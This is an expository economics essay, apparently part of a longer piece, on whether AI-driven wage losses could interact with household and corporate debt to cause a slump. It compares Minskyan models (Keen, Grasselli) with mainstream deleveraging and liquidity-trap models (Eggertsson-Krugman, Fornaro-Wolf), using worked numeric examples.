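A wage cut can make a household just as fragile without any new borrowing. The household in the earlier example has $80,000 in take-home pay, a $240,000 mortgage and payments of $20,000 a year. If the interest rate is 6%, $14,400 of this year's payments goes to interest and $5,600 to principal. The household also needs $50,000 a year for essentials.

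| Yearly pay | Left after essentials | Can it pay the $14,400 interest? | Can it pay the full $20,000? | Kind of borrower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | $30,000 | Yes | Yes | Hedge |
| $68,000 (15% cut) | $18,000 | Yes | No | Speculative |
| $64,000 (20% cut) | $14,000 | No | No | Ponzi |

The family owes $240,000 in every row. It remains a hedge borrower until its pay has fallen by 12.5%, and it becomes a Ponzi borrower when the fall reaches about 19.5%. The range in between is narrow because most of the payment is interest. In practice, an ordinary mortgage requires some principal every month, so as soon as the family enters that range it would have to use its savings, borrow elsewhere or ask the lender for easier terms.

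A loan that was "good on day one", in the Citrini memo's phrase, could still go bad in this way. But lower living costs could reverse the change. If essentials cost 12% less, the family on $64,000 could make its full payment again, though it would have nothing left for anything else.

### Keen's model

In 1995 Keen wrote Minsky's theory as a mathematical model, which Minsky himself had never done. *An analysis of the Keen model for credit expansion, asset price bubbles* (Grasselli and Costa Lima, 2012) works out how the equations behave. Keen started from an older model by the economist Richard Goodwin, in which employment and wages move in cycles. When most people have jobs, wages rise faster than productivity and cut into profits. Firms then invest less, jobs become scarce, wage growth slows and profits recover. In Goodwin's model firms invest exactly what they earn, but Keen lets them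 borrow from banks to invest more when profits are high.

Firms owe all the debt in this model, and households have no mortgages. It can't show directly what happens when displaced workers owe money.

The model tracks three quantities: the wage share ω, the fraction of output paid as wages; the employment rate λ, the fraction of the labor force that has work; and the debt ratio *d*, firms' debt divided by annual output.

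change in ω = ω × (Φ(λ) − α)

change in λ = λ × (*g* − α − β)

change in *d* = κ(π) − π − *g* × *d*

In the first equation, Φ(λ) is the growth rate of real wages, which is higher when more people have jobs, and α is the growth rate of productivity. The wage share rises only when wages grow faster than productivity.

In the second, *g* is the growth rate of output and β is the growth rate of the labor force. Each year there are more workers and each produces more, so output has to grow at the rate α + β to keep the employment rate constant.

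In the third equation, π is the share of output left to firms after wages and interest, or 1 − ω − *r* × *d* at an interest rate of *r*. Firms invest a share κ(π) of output, which rises with profits, and borrow the difference between investment and profits. Investment also determines the growth rate, *g* = κ(π)/ν − δ, where ν is the capital needed to produce one unit of output a year and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. Growth makes existing debt smaller relative to output.

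Grasselli and Costa Lima assume that productivity grows by 2.5%, the labor force grows by 2% and the interest rate is 3%. The economy can then settle at a wage share of 83.6%, employment of 96.9% and firms' debt equal to 7% of a year's output. It can also collapse, with wages and employment falling toward zero and the debt ratio growing without limit. Both outcomes are locally stable, so an economy close enough to either one will move toward it. The collapse is stable whenever the interest rate is higher than the economy's growth rate at extreme levels of debt, which is −1.2% in this example.

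Whether the economy recovers or collapses depends on where it starts. If the wage share starts at 75%, debt at 10% of output and employment at 75%, the economy swings widely and then recovers. If employment starts at 70% instead, it collapses. The higher the initial debt, the fewer starting points lead to recovery.

In the model, a boom precedes the collapse. While many people are out of work, wages lag behind productivity, profits are high and firms borrow heavily to invest. When jobs become plentiful and wages catch up, firms still have to pay interest on that debt. Profits shrink, investment and employment fall, and the debt ratio keeps rising. Weak wages can therefore lead to a debt crisis in the model, but through high profits and corporate borrowing rather than unpaid mortgages.

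These runs are unrealistic. At their starting point, the investment formula has firms investing about 94% of output, and output grows by about 30% a year. The runs show that the equations allow both outcomes, but they are very weak evidence of how close any actual economy is to collapse.

### What faster productivity growth does in the model

Productivity growth, α, appears in the first two equations with a minus sign. If AI made it faster, both the wage share and employment would fall at first. A lower wage share means higher profits, though, and higher profits lead firms to invest more, which raises growth. Grasselli and Costa Lima give formulas for the healthy equilibrium, and one can use them to see what would happen if productivity growth doubled to 5% a year and nothing else changed:

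| Productivity growth | Wage share | Employment | Firms' debt, as share of yearly output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 83.6% | 96.9% | 7% |
| 5% | 79.4% | 97.3% | 86% |

Employment ends up slightly higher despite automation, because wages grow at 5% only when the labor market is tighter. The debt burden is about 12 times as large, because firms have to invest well beyond their profits to keep output growing at 7%. The formulas don't show whether an economy would reach the new equilibrium safely.

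The model also leaves out any choice between workers and machines, because each unit of output needs a fixed amount of both at any given time. *Minskyan classical growth cycles* (Bastidas, Fabre and McIsaac, 2018) built on earlier work in which firms respond to high employment by replacing workers with capital instead of paying higher wages, which dampens the swings in employment and wages. According to *Household debt* (Giraud and Grasselli, 2021), when debt is included, the ability to replace workers widens the range of starting points that lead to healthy growth. This is nearly the opposite of the Citrini memo, where replacing workers drives the economy down.

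Keen's model has a more serious gap for anyone worried about lost wages. Grasselli and Nguyen Huu acknowledge in *Inflation and speculation in a dynamic macroeconomic model* (2014) that consumption is whatever output firms do not invest. Sales therefore never fall short, however little workers earn. *Modern Monetary Circuit Theory, Stability of Interconnected Banking Network* (2015) also points out that a common choice of formulas lets employment exceed 100%, and that Keen's later, extended equations do not explicitly guarantee that output equals consumption plus investment. Grasselli and Costa Lima's version avoids the employment problem by making wages rise without limit as employment approaches 100%.

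### Adding prices and household debt

The original model has no price level, so it cannot produce debt deflation as Fisher meant it. Grasselli and Nguyen Huu add one. In their version, firms gradually adjust prices toward a fixed markup over unit labor cost, so prices fall whenever the wage share is low enough. If firms aim for 1.3 times their unit labor cost, deflation begins when the wage share drops below about 77%. Falling prices then raise the debt ratio, as in Fisher's theory.

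This version has a new kind of slump, in which employment falls toward zero but prices fall fast enough that real wages rise in line with productivity for the few people still working. An economist who looked only at average real wages would miss it. The debt ratio may grow without limit or stay finite.

Giraud and Grasselli move the borrowing to households, who borrow whenever they want to consume more than their income. Here too the economy can settle into steady growth or collapse under debt. The collapse can be stable only if the interest rate exceeds real growth plus inflation, and falling prices make that more likely. When Giraud and Grasselli divide households into workers and investors, inequality keeps widening if and only if the economy is heading toward unlimited debt. An important reason is that workers pay interest to investors.

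But in this model investment takes up whatever output households do not consume. If workers earn and consume less, firms invest more and the economy grows faster, at least at first. This model includes household debt, which Keen's version lacks, and in Keen's version sales never fall short. Neither model therefore covers the displacement case, in which workers with mortgages lose pay and firms lose sales as a result.

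### A boom built on debt

Writers in this tradition worry about both AI investment and wages, but have written more about investment. *Artificial Intelligence* (Wray 2026), Levy Institute working paper 1107, deals with both. By Wray's figures, the AI boom accounted for 40% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025, and the economy outside the technology sector barely grew. Some companies keep debt in separate legal entities, which makes their accounts look healthier. Chip suppliers also invest in the companies that buy their chips.

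Chips are the main cost of a data center, and they often serve as collateral for the loans. Wray expects faster chips to make them obsolete within a few years. The railway and internet booms ended in crashes, but they left behind track and cable that people went on using. Wray doubts this boom will leave much of value. Even without a crash, a slowdown in investment might be enough to hurt lenders and the wider economy.

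Wray cites a 2025 projection that OpenAI's revenue would cover only 47% of its operating costs in 2026, not counting its much larger capital commitments. A company that needs outside money to meet its obligations resembles Minsky's Ponzi borrower, although it does not have to repay shareholders' money. In a later conference talk, *Minsky's Vision and the Coming AI-Induced Crash*, Wray put the argument in terms of Minsky's work.

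Keen shares the worry about investment. Naked Capitalism's *Steve Keen Warns Crash of 2026 Will Be Worse Than 2008* (2025) reported his bleak forecast, though its writer could not tell where some of the debt figures came from. By August 2026 Keen was more restrained about debt. In Szafron's (2026) interview, *Economist who called the 2008 crash says the AI bubble has*, he expected the AI boom to end within a year, with massive losses but no debt crisis like the one in 2007. In data ending in early 2025, new borrowing funded spending worth about 4% to 6% of GDP, compared with 15.4% at the 2006 peak, so a halt in borrowing would reduce spending by much less.

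Keen estimated that revenue from serious AI users was about a fifth of what the companies were spending, but gave Szafron no data to support the estimate. Keen drew a comparison with the railway bubbles of the 19th century. Szafron's account does not mention the job losses that AI might cause.

The stock market could spread the damage. Grasselli and Nguyen Huu's *From debt crises to financial crashes (and back)* (2026) connects Keen's model to a stock market in which speculative borrowing affects the risk of a crash and share returns affect interest rates. Their simulations range from stable growth to repeated booms and busts.

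### Lost wages, and who would be left to buy

The two worries partly conflict. In *Russell's Teapot*, Storm expects AI to disappoint, in part because people have to monitor it and correct its errors, which creates new tasks and jobs. If Storm is right, lenders to AI companies could lose heavily while most workers keep their pay. If AI instead replaces workers as effectively as its backers hope, the companies building it are more likely to repay their loans, and the risk is instead that displaced workers can't repay their mortgages. Both kinds of loss could still happen together, for example if AI replaced many workers but competition kept its price too low to cover the cost of the data centers.

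As of February 2026, Wray saw little displacement. Wages were still growing fairly strongly, only about 10% of American companies made much use of AI to produce goods and services, and middle managers seemed to be losing the most. Wray's argument about lost wages, which comes from the economists Michał Kalecki and Joan Robinson, concerns a future in which machines do nearly all the work.

Suppose firms that make consumer goods pay $70 billion in wages, firms that make machines pay $30 billion, and workers spend everything they earn on consumer goods. The consumer-goods firms take in $100 billion and pay out $70 billion, so their profit is $30 billion, equal to the wages of the workers who make machines. If robots then make the machines, those wages and that profit disappear. If robots also make the consumer goods, there are no wages, and workers can buy nothing. In Wray's account, profits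 could then come only from owners' consumption, government deficits, or a trade surplus. For money profits to keep growing, owners would have to borrow more and more to consume.

Wray leaves out one source of profit. A company that buys robots pays the company that makes them, and if the maker has no wages to pay, most of that payment is profit. Profits could last as long as companies kept buying machines from one another. It's hard to see why they would do so for long if few people could afford what the machines produced, unless the owners wanted the output themselves. The outcome depends heavily on how the owners spend their money, as it does in the model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas.

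The same arithmetic connects the two worries. People now build the data centers, and their wages become other firms' sales. If construction stopped, those wages would stop, whether or not AI had replaced anyone.

### Unemployment with rising prices

Job losses need not bring falling prices. In January 2026 the British writer Richard Murphy predicted on his blog, Tax Research UK, that AI would cause both unemployment and inflation. Companies would use AI mainly to cut staff, which would reduce spending. At the same time, a chip shortage could raise the cost of information technology by up to 20% in a year, and consumers would pay for the electricity grid and water that data centers need. Murphy expects the Bank of England to respond to the inflation by keeping interest rates too high for too long, which would deepen the recession. He calls this outcome an absolute certainty, but the evidence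 in his post falls far short of that, because a jump in chip and power prices need not turn into lasting inflation.

Inflation helps borrowers only if their incomes rise too. If the household with the $240,000 mortgage takes a 20% pay cut, it has $14,000 left after essentials to cover $14,400 in interest. If essentials then cost 5% more, it has only $11,500 left.

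## The mainstream account: debtors, savers and the limits of interest rates

Keen complained that most economists ignore private debt. Their reason was that one person's debt is another person's asset, so when prices fall, debtors become poorer and their creditors become richer by the same amount. Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the Federal Reserve, raised this objection to Fisher's theory in a passage quoted in *Oh My, Paul Krugman Edition* (Keen, 2013). He argued that unless the two groups differ implausibly in how much of an extra dollar they spend, "pure redistributions should have no significant macro-economic effects". For example, if falling prices shift $100 billion of purchasing power from debtors to creditors, and debtors spend 90 cents of an extra dollar while creditors spend 85 cents, total spending falls by only $5 billion.

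The gap is much wider when debtors cannot borrow more. A family at its credit limit has to cut its spending by a dollar for every dollar it loses, while its creditor may save nearly all of the gain. *Debt, Deleveraging, and the Liquidity Trap* (Gauti Eggertsson and Paul Krugman, 2012) presents the best-known model of this. The model uses the ordinary tools of mainstream economics, and its basic version has no banks.

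### When borrowers have to cut back

In the simplest version, the economy produces a fixed amount *Y* each year, half of which goes to patient savers and half to impatient borrowers. Savers value a dollar of spending next year at β times a dollar of spending now, so if β is 0.96, they lend to borrowers at about 4.2%. Borrowers always borrow up to a limit on what they may owe by the next year, including interest.

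Suppose income is 100 and the limit is 60. Each year borrowers repay 60 and take out new loans of 57.6, which grow to 60 with interest. That leaves them 47.6 to spend out of their income of 50. Savers spend 52.4.

Then the limit drops from *D*-high to *D*-low, because people realize that they have been treating too much debt as safe. Borrowers have one year to comply. The economy can still produce 100, so savers have to buy what borrowers no longer can, and they will do so only if a lower interest rate makes saving less attractive. The natural rate of interest is the real rate at which spending just matches what the economy can produce. Here it is given by

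1 + natural rate = (*Y*/2 + *D*-low) / (β × (*Y*/2 + *D*-high))

It is negative whenever

β × *D*-high − *D*-low > (1 − β) × *Y*/2

The left side is how much borrowers must cut their spending even if new loans carry no interest. The right side is roughly how much savers would add to their spending at an interest rate of zero. With the numbers above, the condition is 57.6 − *D*-low > 2, so any new limit below 55.6 makes the natural rate negative. A cut of just over 7% is enough, partly because savers in this model bring forward only about 1% more spending for each percentage point off the interest rate.

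If the new limit is 50, the natural rate is −5.3%, which a central bank cannot easily deliver. *Fundamental Driven Liquidity Traps* (Eggertsson and Egiev, 2019) explains that nobody lends a dollar to get back less than a dollar when they could keep the cash. Economists call the resulting floor on interest rates the zero lower bound, and an economy stuck at it is in a liquidity trap.

The real rate can still be negative if people expect prices to rise. In the simple version, prices move freely, and everyone expects them to return to their old level after the crisis. So prices drop by 5.3% immediately, and the expected inflation as they recover gets savers to spend.

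That calculation assumes indexed debts, which shrink in dollars when prices fall. If the debts are nominal, the 5.3% fall makes the old debt of 60 worth 63.4 in goods. Borrowers have to cut back further, and prices have to fall by 8.1%. That raises the real debt again, so the necessary fall becomes 9.7%, and so on. This is Fisher's spiral, which with these numbers stops at a fall of 11.7%.

Prices do not usually move this freely. Eggertsson and Egiev also consider the case where prices are fixed in the short run, and the last column of this table comes from their spending equations.

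| | Before | Indexed debt, free prices | Nominal debt, free prices | Nominal debt, fixed prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price level | 100 | 94.7 | 88.3 | 100 |
| Old debt, in goods | 60 | 60 | 67.9 | 60 |
| Borrowers' spending, in goods | 47.6 | 42.8 | 38.7 | 34.2 |
| Savers' spending, in goods | 52.4 | 57.2 | 61.3 | 54.2 |
| Output | 100 | 100 | 100 | 88.3 |

With fixed prices and an interest rate of zero, savers spend 54.2. Borrowers would spend 40 if their income did not fall, since they repay 60 and can borrow only 50. The two groups' combined spending would leave 5.8 of output unsold. Firms then produce less, and borrowers, who bear half of the resulting loss of income, cut their spending by as much as they lose. This doubles the shortfall to 11.7.

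Total nominal spending falls by 11.7% in both columns with nominal debt. The loss appears as deflation if prices are free to fall, and as lost output and jobs if they are fixed. Debt can therefore cause a serious slump without any deflation.

The model can also account for job losses from automation, which this example leaves out. In an extension, Eggertsson and Krugman let the borrowing limit depend on borrowers' expected future after-tax income. If the limit were proportional to that income, a 10% fall in expected income would lower the limit from 60 to 54, which is enough to make the natural rate negative. This could happen while borrowers were still employed, if lenders doubted that the borrowers' jobs would last.

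The single year is the least realistic assumption. A lender cannot normally call in a mortgage because the borrower's prospects have worsened, so most families would keep to the old schedule and find it harder to borrow more. That would spread the cut in spending over several years and make it smaller in each. Eggertsson and Krugman acknowledge that their timing is crude, and they also try a version in which borrowers choose how quickly to pay down debt. In that version, a debt overhang of 30% still lowers output by about 7% at first and keeps the interest rate at zero for ten quarters.

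### Toil and flexibility

At the zero lower bound, some changes that normally help an economy can hurt it. One example is what Eggertsson and Krugman call the paradox of toil, in which an increase in what the economy can produce reduces what it actually produces. They include higher productivity among the possible causes, so AI could have this effect. Firms that can make more at lower cost cut their prices. Lower prices raise the real value of borrowers' debts, so borrowers spend less. Savers have no reason to spend more, because the interest rate cannot fall. Sales drop, and firms need fewer workers.

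The paradox of flexibility is that when the interest rate is stuck, more flexible wages and prices make a slump deeper. Economists often recommend flexibility in a slump, on the theory that unemployed workers will find jobs once they accept lower pay. But if lower pay leads to lower prices and the interest rate can't adjust, the main effect is to raise the real value of debts.

Both results depend on what people expect prices to do next. In the simple version above, a fall in prices helps, because people expect prices to recover. In the version with the paradoxes, the central bank stabilizes prices at whatever level they have reached. To see the difference, suppose prices fall by 5% in the earlier example, where output was 88.3 with prices fixed.

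| | Output if people expect prices to recover | Output if people expect prices to stay down |
|---|---|---|
| Prices do not fall | 88.3 | 88.3 |
| Prices fall by 5% | 93.0 | 82.0 |

(These figures exclude changes in how much people want to work.) A believable promise to bring prices back up, which is what Fisher meant by reflation, would therefore remove the paradoxes. Eggertsson and Krugman think such a promise would be hard to believe, because central bankers see themselves as defenders against inflation and would be tempted to break it once the crisis had passed.

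The paradoxes also disappear when the central bank can still cut its interest rate. Suppose the debt limit falls only to 57. The central bank can then cut from 4.2% to the natural rate of 1.3%, savers' extra spending offsets borrowers' cutbacks, and there is no slump. If better technology then pushes prices down, the central bank can cut by more than inflation has fallen. This lowers the real rate, which raises spending by more than the heavier debts reduce it. Higher productivity therefore raises output again, as one would expect. The outcome depends heavily on how far interest rates are above zero when the shock arrives.

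### Public debt as a cure for private debt

It sounds odd to treat a problem caused by borrowing with more borrowing. Eggertsson and Krugman reply that it matters who owes the money. A government that can still borrow cheaply is in a different position from a family at its limit. It can spend while families pay down their debts, and repay its own debt after they have finished. In the example with fixed prices, purchases of about 5.8 would restore the missing 11.7 of output, because borrowers spend the income they get back. (This ignores a small cut in spending by savers who expect to pay the taxes later.)

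In their full model with slow-moving prices, an extra dollar of government purchases raises output by $1.50 if borrowers at their limit receive a third of all income, and by $2.50 if they receive half. In the version with the ten-quarter trap, extra purchases equal to 1% of output shrink the initial slump from 7% to 0.7%, a far bigger effect than anyone has measured. The studies they cite estimate that a dollar of spending raised output by $0.50 to $1.00 around the Second World War, when interest rates were also close to zero, and by $1.50 to $2.20 in comparisons between US states.

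In *Discussion of "Debt, Deleveraging and the Liquidity Trap"*, a response to an early draft, Martin Eichenbaum (2011) doubted that the model described the 2008 crisis. He asked for evidence that many people spend a tax cut rather than save it for the higher taxes that will follow, and that households' debt limits fell sharply before the crisis, as the model assumes. Americans' saving rate did rise from about 2% in 2007 to about 5.5%, but that could have been a reaction to the crisis. Eichenbaum suspected that the trouble started in the financial sector, in which case better regulation would do more than tax rebates to prevent a repeat.

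The third criticism is that Fisher's mechanism cannot have contributed much to the crisis, though it may have mattered in the Great Depression, because Eichenbaum estimates that the shocks behind the crisis lowered inflation by only about one percentage point. This seems right, but it barely weakens the rest of the theory, since borrowers can cause a slump without any fall in prices. Eggertsson and Krugman also cite research by Atif Mian and Amir Sufi, who found that spending fell more in US counties where households owed more. This is some evidence that household debt did harm of its own, wherever the crisis began.

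### When lending itself becomes more expensive

Bernanke dismissed pure redistribution as a cause of the Great Depression, but he argued in a 1983 paper that debt mattered because bank failures and bankrupt borrowers had raised the cost of credit intermediation. This is the cost of getting money from savers to borrowers who will repay it, and it includes checking applicants, monitoring borrowers and absorbing losses on bad loans. When a local bank closed, its knowledge of its customers was lost. Sound borrowers then had to pay more or could not borrow at all, even when interest rates on safe government bonds were low.

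Bernanke later developed the idea with Mark Gertler and Simon Gilchrist into what they called the financial accelerator. Lenders charge less when borrowers have more of their own wealth at stake, so a fall in borrowers' wealth makes credit more expensive, which reduces spending and lowers their wealth again. Suppose a company has assets of $100 million and debts of $60 million, so its net worth is $40 million. If its assets lose 10% of their value, its net worth falls by 25%, to $30 million. If its lender limits its assets to 2.5 times its net worth, the company can now hold only $75 million in assets and has to sell $15 million. If many companies sell at once, prices fall again.

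This works through households too, because homeowners can lose their equity in the same way. It also weakens the central bank, which controls the interest rate on safe loans but has less influence over what risky borrowers pay. Eichenbaum's discussion includes a model in which a jump in the cost of intermediation adds 3.6 percentage points to the gap between borrowers' interest rate and the safe rate. In the ten-quarter trap that Eggertsson and Krugman describe, borrowers pay 11.4% while the safe rate is zero.

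AI could raise these costs too. A lender who cannot tell which accountants will still have well-paid jobs in five years may charge all of them higher interest rates or ask them for larger down payments.

### Applying the framework to AI

During the Covid pandemic, Veronica Guerrieri, Guido Lorenzoni, Ludwig Straub and Iván Werning asked whether closing one part of an economy could cut spending by more than it cut production. Suppose restaurants and shops each pay $50 billion in wages, and every worker divides their spending equally between the two. Then the restaurants close. Their workers lose their pay and stop buying $25 billion of goods from the shops. The shops' workers can no longer spend $25 billion on restaurant meals. Unless they spend all of it in the shops instead, the shops lose sales and lay people off, even though they can supply as much as before. The risk is greatest when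 people don't see the two kinds of goods as substitutes, and when workers who lose their pay cannot borrow.

An industry that automates keeps selling its product, while a closed restaurant does not, so in this respect layoffs from automation leave a bigger gap between supply and spending than layoffs from restaurant closures. But the lost wages go to owners as higher profits or to customers as lower prices, and either group may spend the money.

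*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) uses a mainstream model in which workers spend everything they earn, while owners of capital value wealth for its own sake and save more of their income as they get richer. AI lets firms automate more tasks, which raises owners' share of income from 40% to 43%. With full employment, output would eventually rise by 10%. If the central bank keeps the real interest rate unchanged, output falls by 7% instead.

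The 7% fall in output follows from what owners spend. Since workers spend all their pay, owners' income equals what owners spend on consumption and investment. At an unchanged interest rate, they have no reason to spend more in total, so their income stays at 40. If 40 is now 43% of output, output must be 93. Workers' income falls from 60 to 53, and the owners are no better off. This is close to the argument that Wray took from Kalecki and Robinson, so the two schools agree on this point.

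Each firm automates to save money and ignores the sales that other firms lose, much as in the model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas. Fornaro and Wolf add a central bank that can prevent the slump. The natural rate rises at first, because firms invest heavily in automation, and later falls below where it started. With the paper's numbers, the long-run fall is only about 0.8 percentage points, so a modest cut turns a 7% loss into a 10% gain if the central bank keeps it in place. Spending in real economies is probably less sensitive to interest rates than in the model, so the cut would probably have to be bigger.

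Fornaro and Wolf's model enters a liquidity trap only when they set the starting real interest rate at about 0.5% and do not let the real rate fall below zero. A central bank that began with more room to cut rates, or could count on some inflation, would avoid the trap in this example. Fornaro and Wolf say they are not predicting a slump, or even calling it the most likely outcome.

They also find that automation can raise inflation in its early stages. If machines reduce the demand for workers, full employment requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut dollar wages, so prices have to rise instead. By contrast, Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, argues that AI will hold inflation down and could make room for lower interest rates, according to *From AI productivity to disinflation* (Thiagarajan, Mocuta and Im, 2026).

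*Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*, a Bank of Canada staff paper (Brault, Haghighi and Yang, 2026), builds on work by Guerrieri and colleagues to study an economy where only one sector adopts AI. AI can make workers more productive at their existing tasks (augmentation) or take tasks away from them (automation). Both reduce the demand for labor in the short run, because prices do not fall enough to attract the customers needed to keep all workers busy. When the two raise output equally, restoring full employment takes a rate cut of 1.48 percentage points after augmentation and 3.34 points after automation. A central bank with its rate at 3% could not make the second cut in full.

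Even when there is room to cut interest rates, a cut large enough to help the sector with AI pushes up prices in the other sector, because the central bank sets one rate for the whole economy. If augmentation is widespread, falling prices in the AI sector can offset these increases in average inflation, and Brault and colleagues warn that a central bank watching only the average would underestimate the disruption. They also think that supporting jobs at existing wages could delay a move to other work that has to happen eventually.

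These results would be weaker if AI raised pay. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) works out when wages rise even though labor's share of income falls. Labor's share falls if the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace workers with AI, is above 1. Wages still rise if it is below 1/α, where α is ordinary capital's share of income. If α is a third, both happen when the elasticity is between 1 and 3.

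None of these models of AI includes indebted workers. In the Fornaro and Wolf model workers cannot borrow at all, and Brault and colleagues assume a single typical household, so no household owes money to another. Eggertsson and Krugman include debt but not displacement. A model that combined debt and displacement would probably show a larger fall in spending than either produces alone, provided that many of the people losing pay were also at their credit limits.

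### Where the two accounts disagree

In March 2012, Keen and Krugman argued on their blogs about whether new lending adds to total spending. Keen held that it does. Krugman answered that when someone saves money in a bank and the bank lends it out, overall spending need not rise. In another post, quoted by openDemocracy, he called banks "just one channel linking lenders to borrowers". Keen's supporters replied that banks do not work that way. Credit Writedowns' *On bank lending's creating deposits and Paul Krugman's response* (2012) cited Alan Holmes, who wrote in 1969 that banks make loans first and look for the reserves later. J. W. Mason, who traced the history of household debt with Jayadev, wrote in *The Case of Keen* that "no real information was exchanged".

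Krugman and Keen's quarrel was partly about words. In the model Krugman published with Eggertsson that same year, a borrower at the debt limit who takes out a dollar less in new loans spends a dollar less, and at the zero lower bound savers do not make up the difference. Keen would describe the result in much the same way. In December 2013, Krugman estimated that debt had been growing by about 2% of GDP a year before the crisis, and that an end to this growth would reduce demand by about 2% of GDP, other things equal. Keen welcomed this as a change of mind, though he counted companies' debts too and put the reduction closer to 12%. It may not have been much of a change, because "other things equal" excludes the cut in interest rates that Krugman would normally expect to offset the lost demand.

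Economists disagree about whether banks need savings before they can lend, and a model's results depend on which view it assumes. *Banks are not intermediaries of loanable funds* (Jakab and Kumhof, 2015) compares pairs of models that start from the same position and face the same shocks. In one model of each pair, banks have to collect savings before they can lend, while in the other they create deposits by lending. In one test, borrowers become about 30% less risky over six quarters. Banks that depend on savings cannot quickly lend much more, so they mainly respond by cutting the margin they add to their interest rates, by about 0.9 of a percentage point. Banks that create money expand their lending right away. Across the tests, lending changes far more and far faster in the second kind of model, with much greater effects on the economy. In a downturn, banks in the second kind of model also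 refuse loans to some customers instead of just charging everyone more.

Jakab and Kumhof call their choice of numbers illustrative, and the loans in their models mostly fund investment, so the results do not show how large the effect would be for displaced workers. But their models use standard mainstream methods, including a central bank that changes interest rates in response to inflation, so the mainstream account can include banks that create money.

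Suppose AI moves $10 billion a year from workers, who spend 90 cents of each dollar, to owners, who spend 40 cents. Under either account, spending falls by $5 billion. Suppose also that displaced workers, and others worried about their jobs, reduce their net borrowing by $3 billion and their spending by the same amount. The total shortfall in spending is then $8 billion.

| | Mainstream account | Endogenous-money account |
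|---|---|---|
| Lending | Falls, and lower interest rates encourage others to borrow or spend | Falls quickly, and the money supply with it; no pool of savings waits for other borrowers |
| If the central bank can still cut rates | A big enough cut replaces the $8 billion, possibly with some inflation | A cut helps only if creditworthy people want to borrow more |
| If rates are already at zero | Spending falls by more than $8 billion as others lose income | The same |
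| How it ends | Borrowers reach their new limit and spending recovers | Spending may stay low until defaults or government deficits reduce the burden |

The two accounts forecast nearly the same outcome when interest rates are at zero and differ most when rates are well above zero. The mainstream account implies that if well-paid workers lost income and the central bank cut rates sharply, other households and companies would soon borrow and spend more. If total lending kept shrinking despite the cuts, that would support Keen's account, unless banks were refusing sound borrowers because of their own losses, in which case Bernanke's explanation would fit just as well.

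## The case that cheaper production is harmless or helpful

Other economists and investors doubt there would be much of a slump for a central bank to prevent. They see AI as a positive supply shock, a change that lets the economy produce more at lower cost. The best-known statement of this view is Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), the trading firm's reply to the Citrini memo. It argues that companies that can produce more cheaply will cut their prices, earn wider margins, or both. Lower prices let people buy more with the same pay, and wider margins give companies more to invest.

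Citadel Securities thinks demand would fall for a long time only if, all at once, AI adoption sped up greatly, AI replaced nearly all workers, governments did not respond, there was very little new investment, and computing power was unlimited. Steam, electricity and computers all eventually raised real incomes. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted that such progress would cut the working week to 15 hours by now, but people mostly chose to consume more instead.

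### What might slow the layoffs

New technologies usually spread along an S-curve, slowly while they are expensive and unfamiliar, then quickly, then slowly again once most of those who would benefit have them. Citadel Securities adds that the share of Americans using AI at work every day had been stable.

The speed of job losses matters a great deal for debt. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5% of workers retire in an average year. An economy that lost 20% of its jobs over 20 years would lose 1% a year, and employers could manage that by not replacing some retirees. Young people would struggle to find work, but few of them have mortgages yet. If the same loss took four years, it would be 5% a year, and employers would have to lay off mid-career workers. However, a slow start is weak evidence that later losses will also be slow.

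The cost of computing could also slow displacement. Replacing office workers would take far more computing power than companies use now, and if demand made the computing power needed to replace a worker more expensive than the worker, companies would keep the worker. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example with very many firms, raising the price of AI from 30% to 50% of a wage would cut the share of jobs automated from 70% to 50%.

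But the price of AI may have to rise a long way before workers become the cheaper choice. Citrini's product manager earned $15,000 a month, 75 times the price of the $200 AI agent. The $200 figure is fictional, but even at $2,000 the agent's price would have to rise 7.5-fold to match her pay. In a later note, *The Frontier Is Not for Everyone*, Citadel Securities itself expects much of the economy to use cheaper models that are "good enough", which would make rising AI prices less of a limit on replacing workers.

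Citadel Securities also expects AI to complement many workers rather than replace them. Microsoft Office made office workers more useful, although people once feared it would replace them. Many jobs include physical work, supervision or legal responsibility that is costly to automate.

A formula from Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, gives a sense of how much protection this offers. They treat a job as a bundle of core tasks and assume that a person keeps it until AI can do all of them. If AI can do a share β of all tasks, and a job's τ core tasks are a random draw from them, the chance that the job disappears is β multiplied by itself τ times:

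| Share of tasks AI can do | Jobs lost, if each has 1 core task | If each has 5 | If each has 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 60% |

Jobs with many tasks are safe for a long time and then disappear quickly, so workers and lenders could easily assume the safe period will last. The formula is also too optimistic in one respect, because a company can give the remaining tasks of ten half-automated jobs to five people and lay off the other five.

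### Could automation run out of savings?

Edhan and Hellman focus mainly on another limit on automation, which is workers' savings. These savings finance part of the investment in data centers and software, so if automation cuts workers' pay too quickly, it can undermine its own funding. This danger ends at what the paper calls breakaway, the point where savings from capital and AI income cover all the investment that continued automation needs.

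Suppose a country's income is 100. Workers earn 60 and save 10% of it, while owners of capital and AI earn 40 and save 40%. Workers therefore save 6 and owners save 16. If automation needs investment of 20 a year, workers' savings still have to fund 4 of that.

If AI moves 20 of income from workers to owners, workers save only 4 but owners save 24, which can fund further automation. With these numbers, displacement removes the brake on automation. The brake would hold only if replacing workers lowered total income, or if each further task cost so much more to automate that owners' savings could not keep up. In the paper's model, total income can fall when AI is worse at the tasks than the people it replaces. Even then, the shift of income toward AI's owners may be enough to keep automation going. The paper is purely theoretical and does not estimate how close any economy is to breakaway.

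Edhan and Hellman ask whether people will save enough to pay for automation, which is nearly the reverse of Citrini's worry about whether they will spend enough to buy what it produces. If owners save most of what they gain, funding automation is unlikely to be the problem.

### Whether owners spend what workers lose

Citadel Securities concedes that owners spend a smaller share of each extra dollar than workers do, but points out that profits "can be reinvested, distributed, taxed, or spent." Whether this would make up for workers' lost spending depends on how much of the profits is used in these ways.

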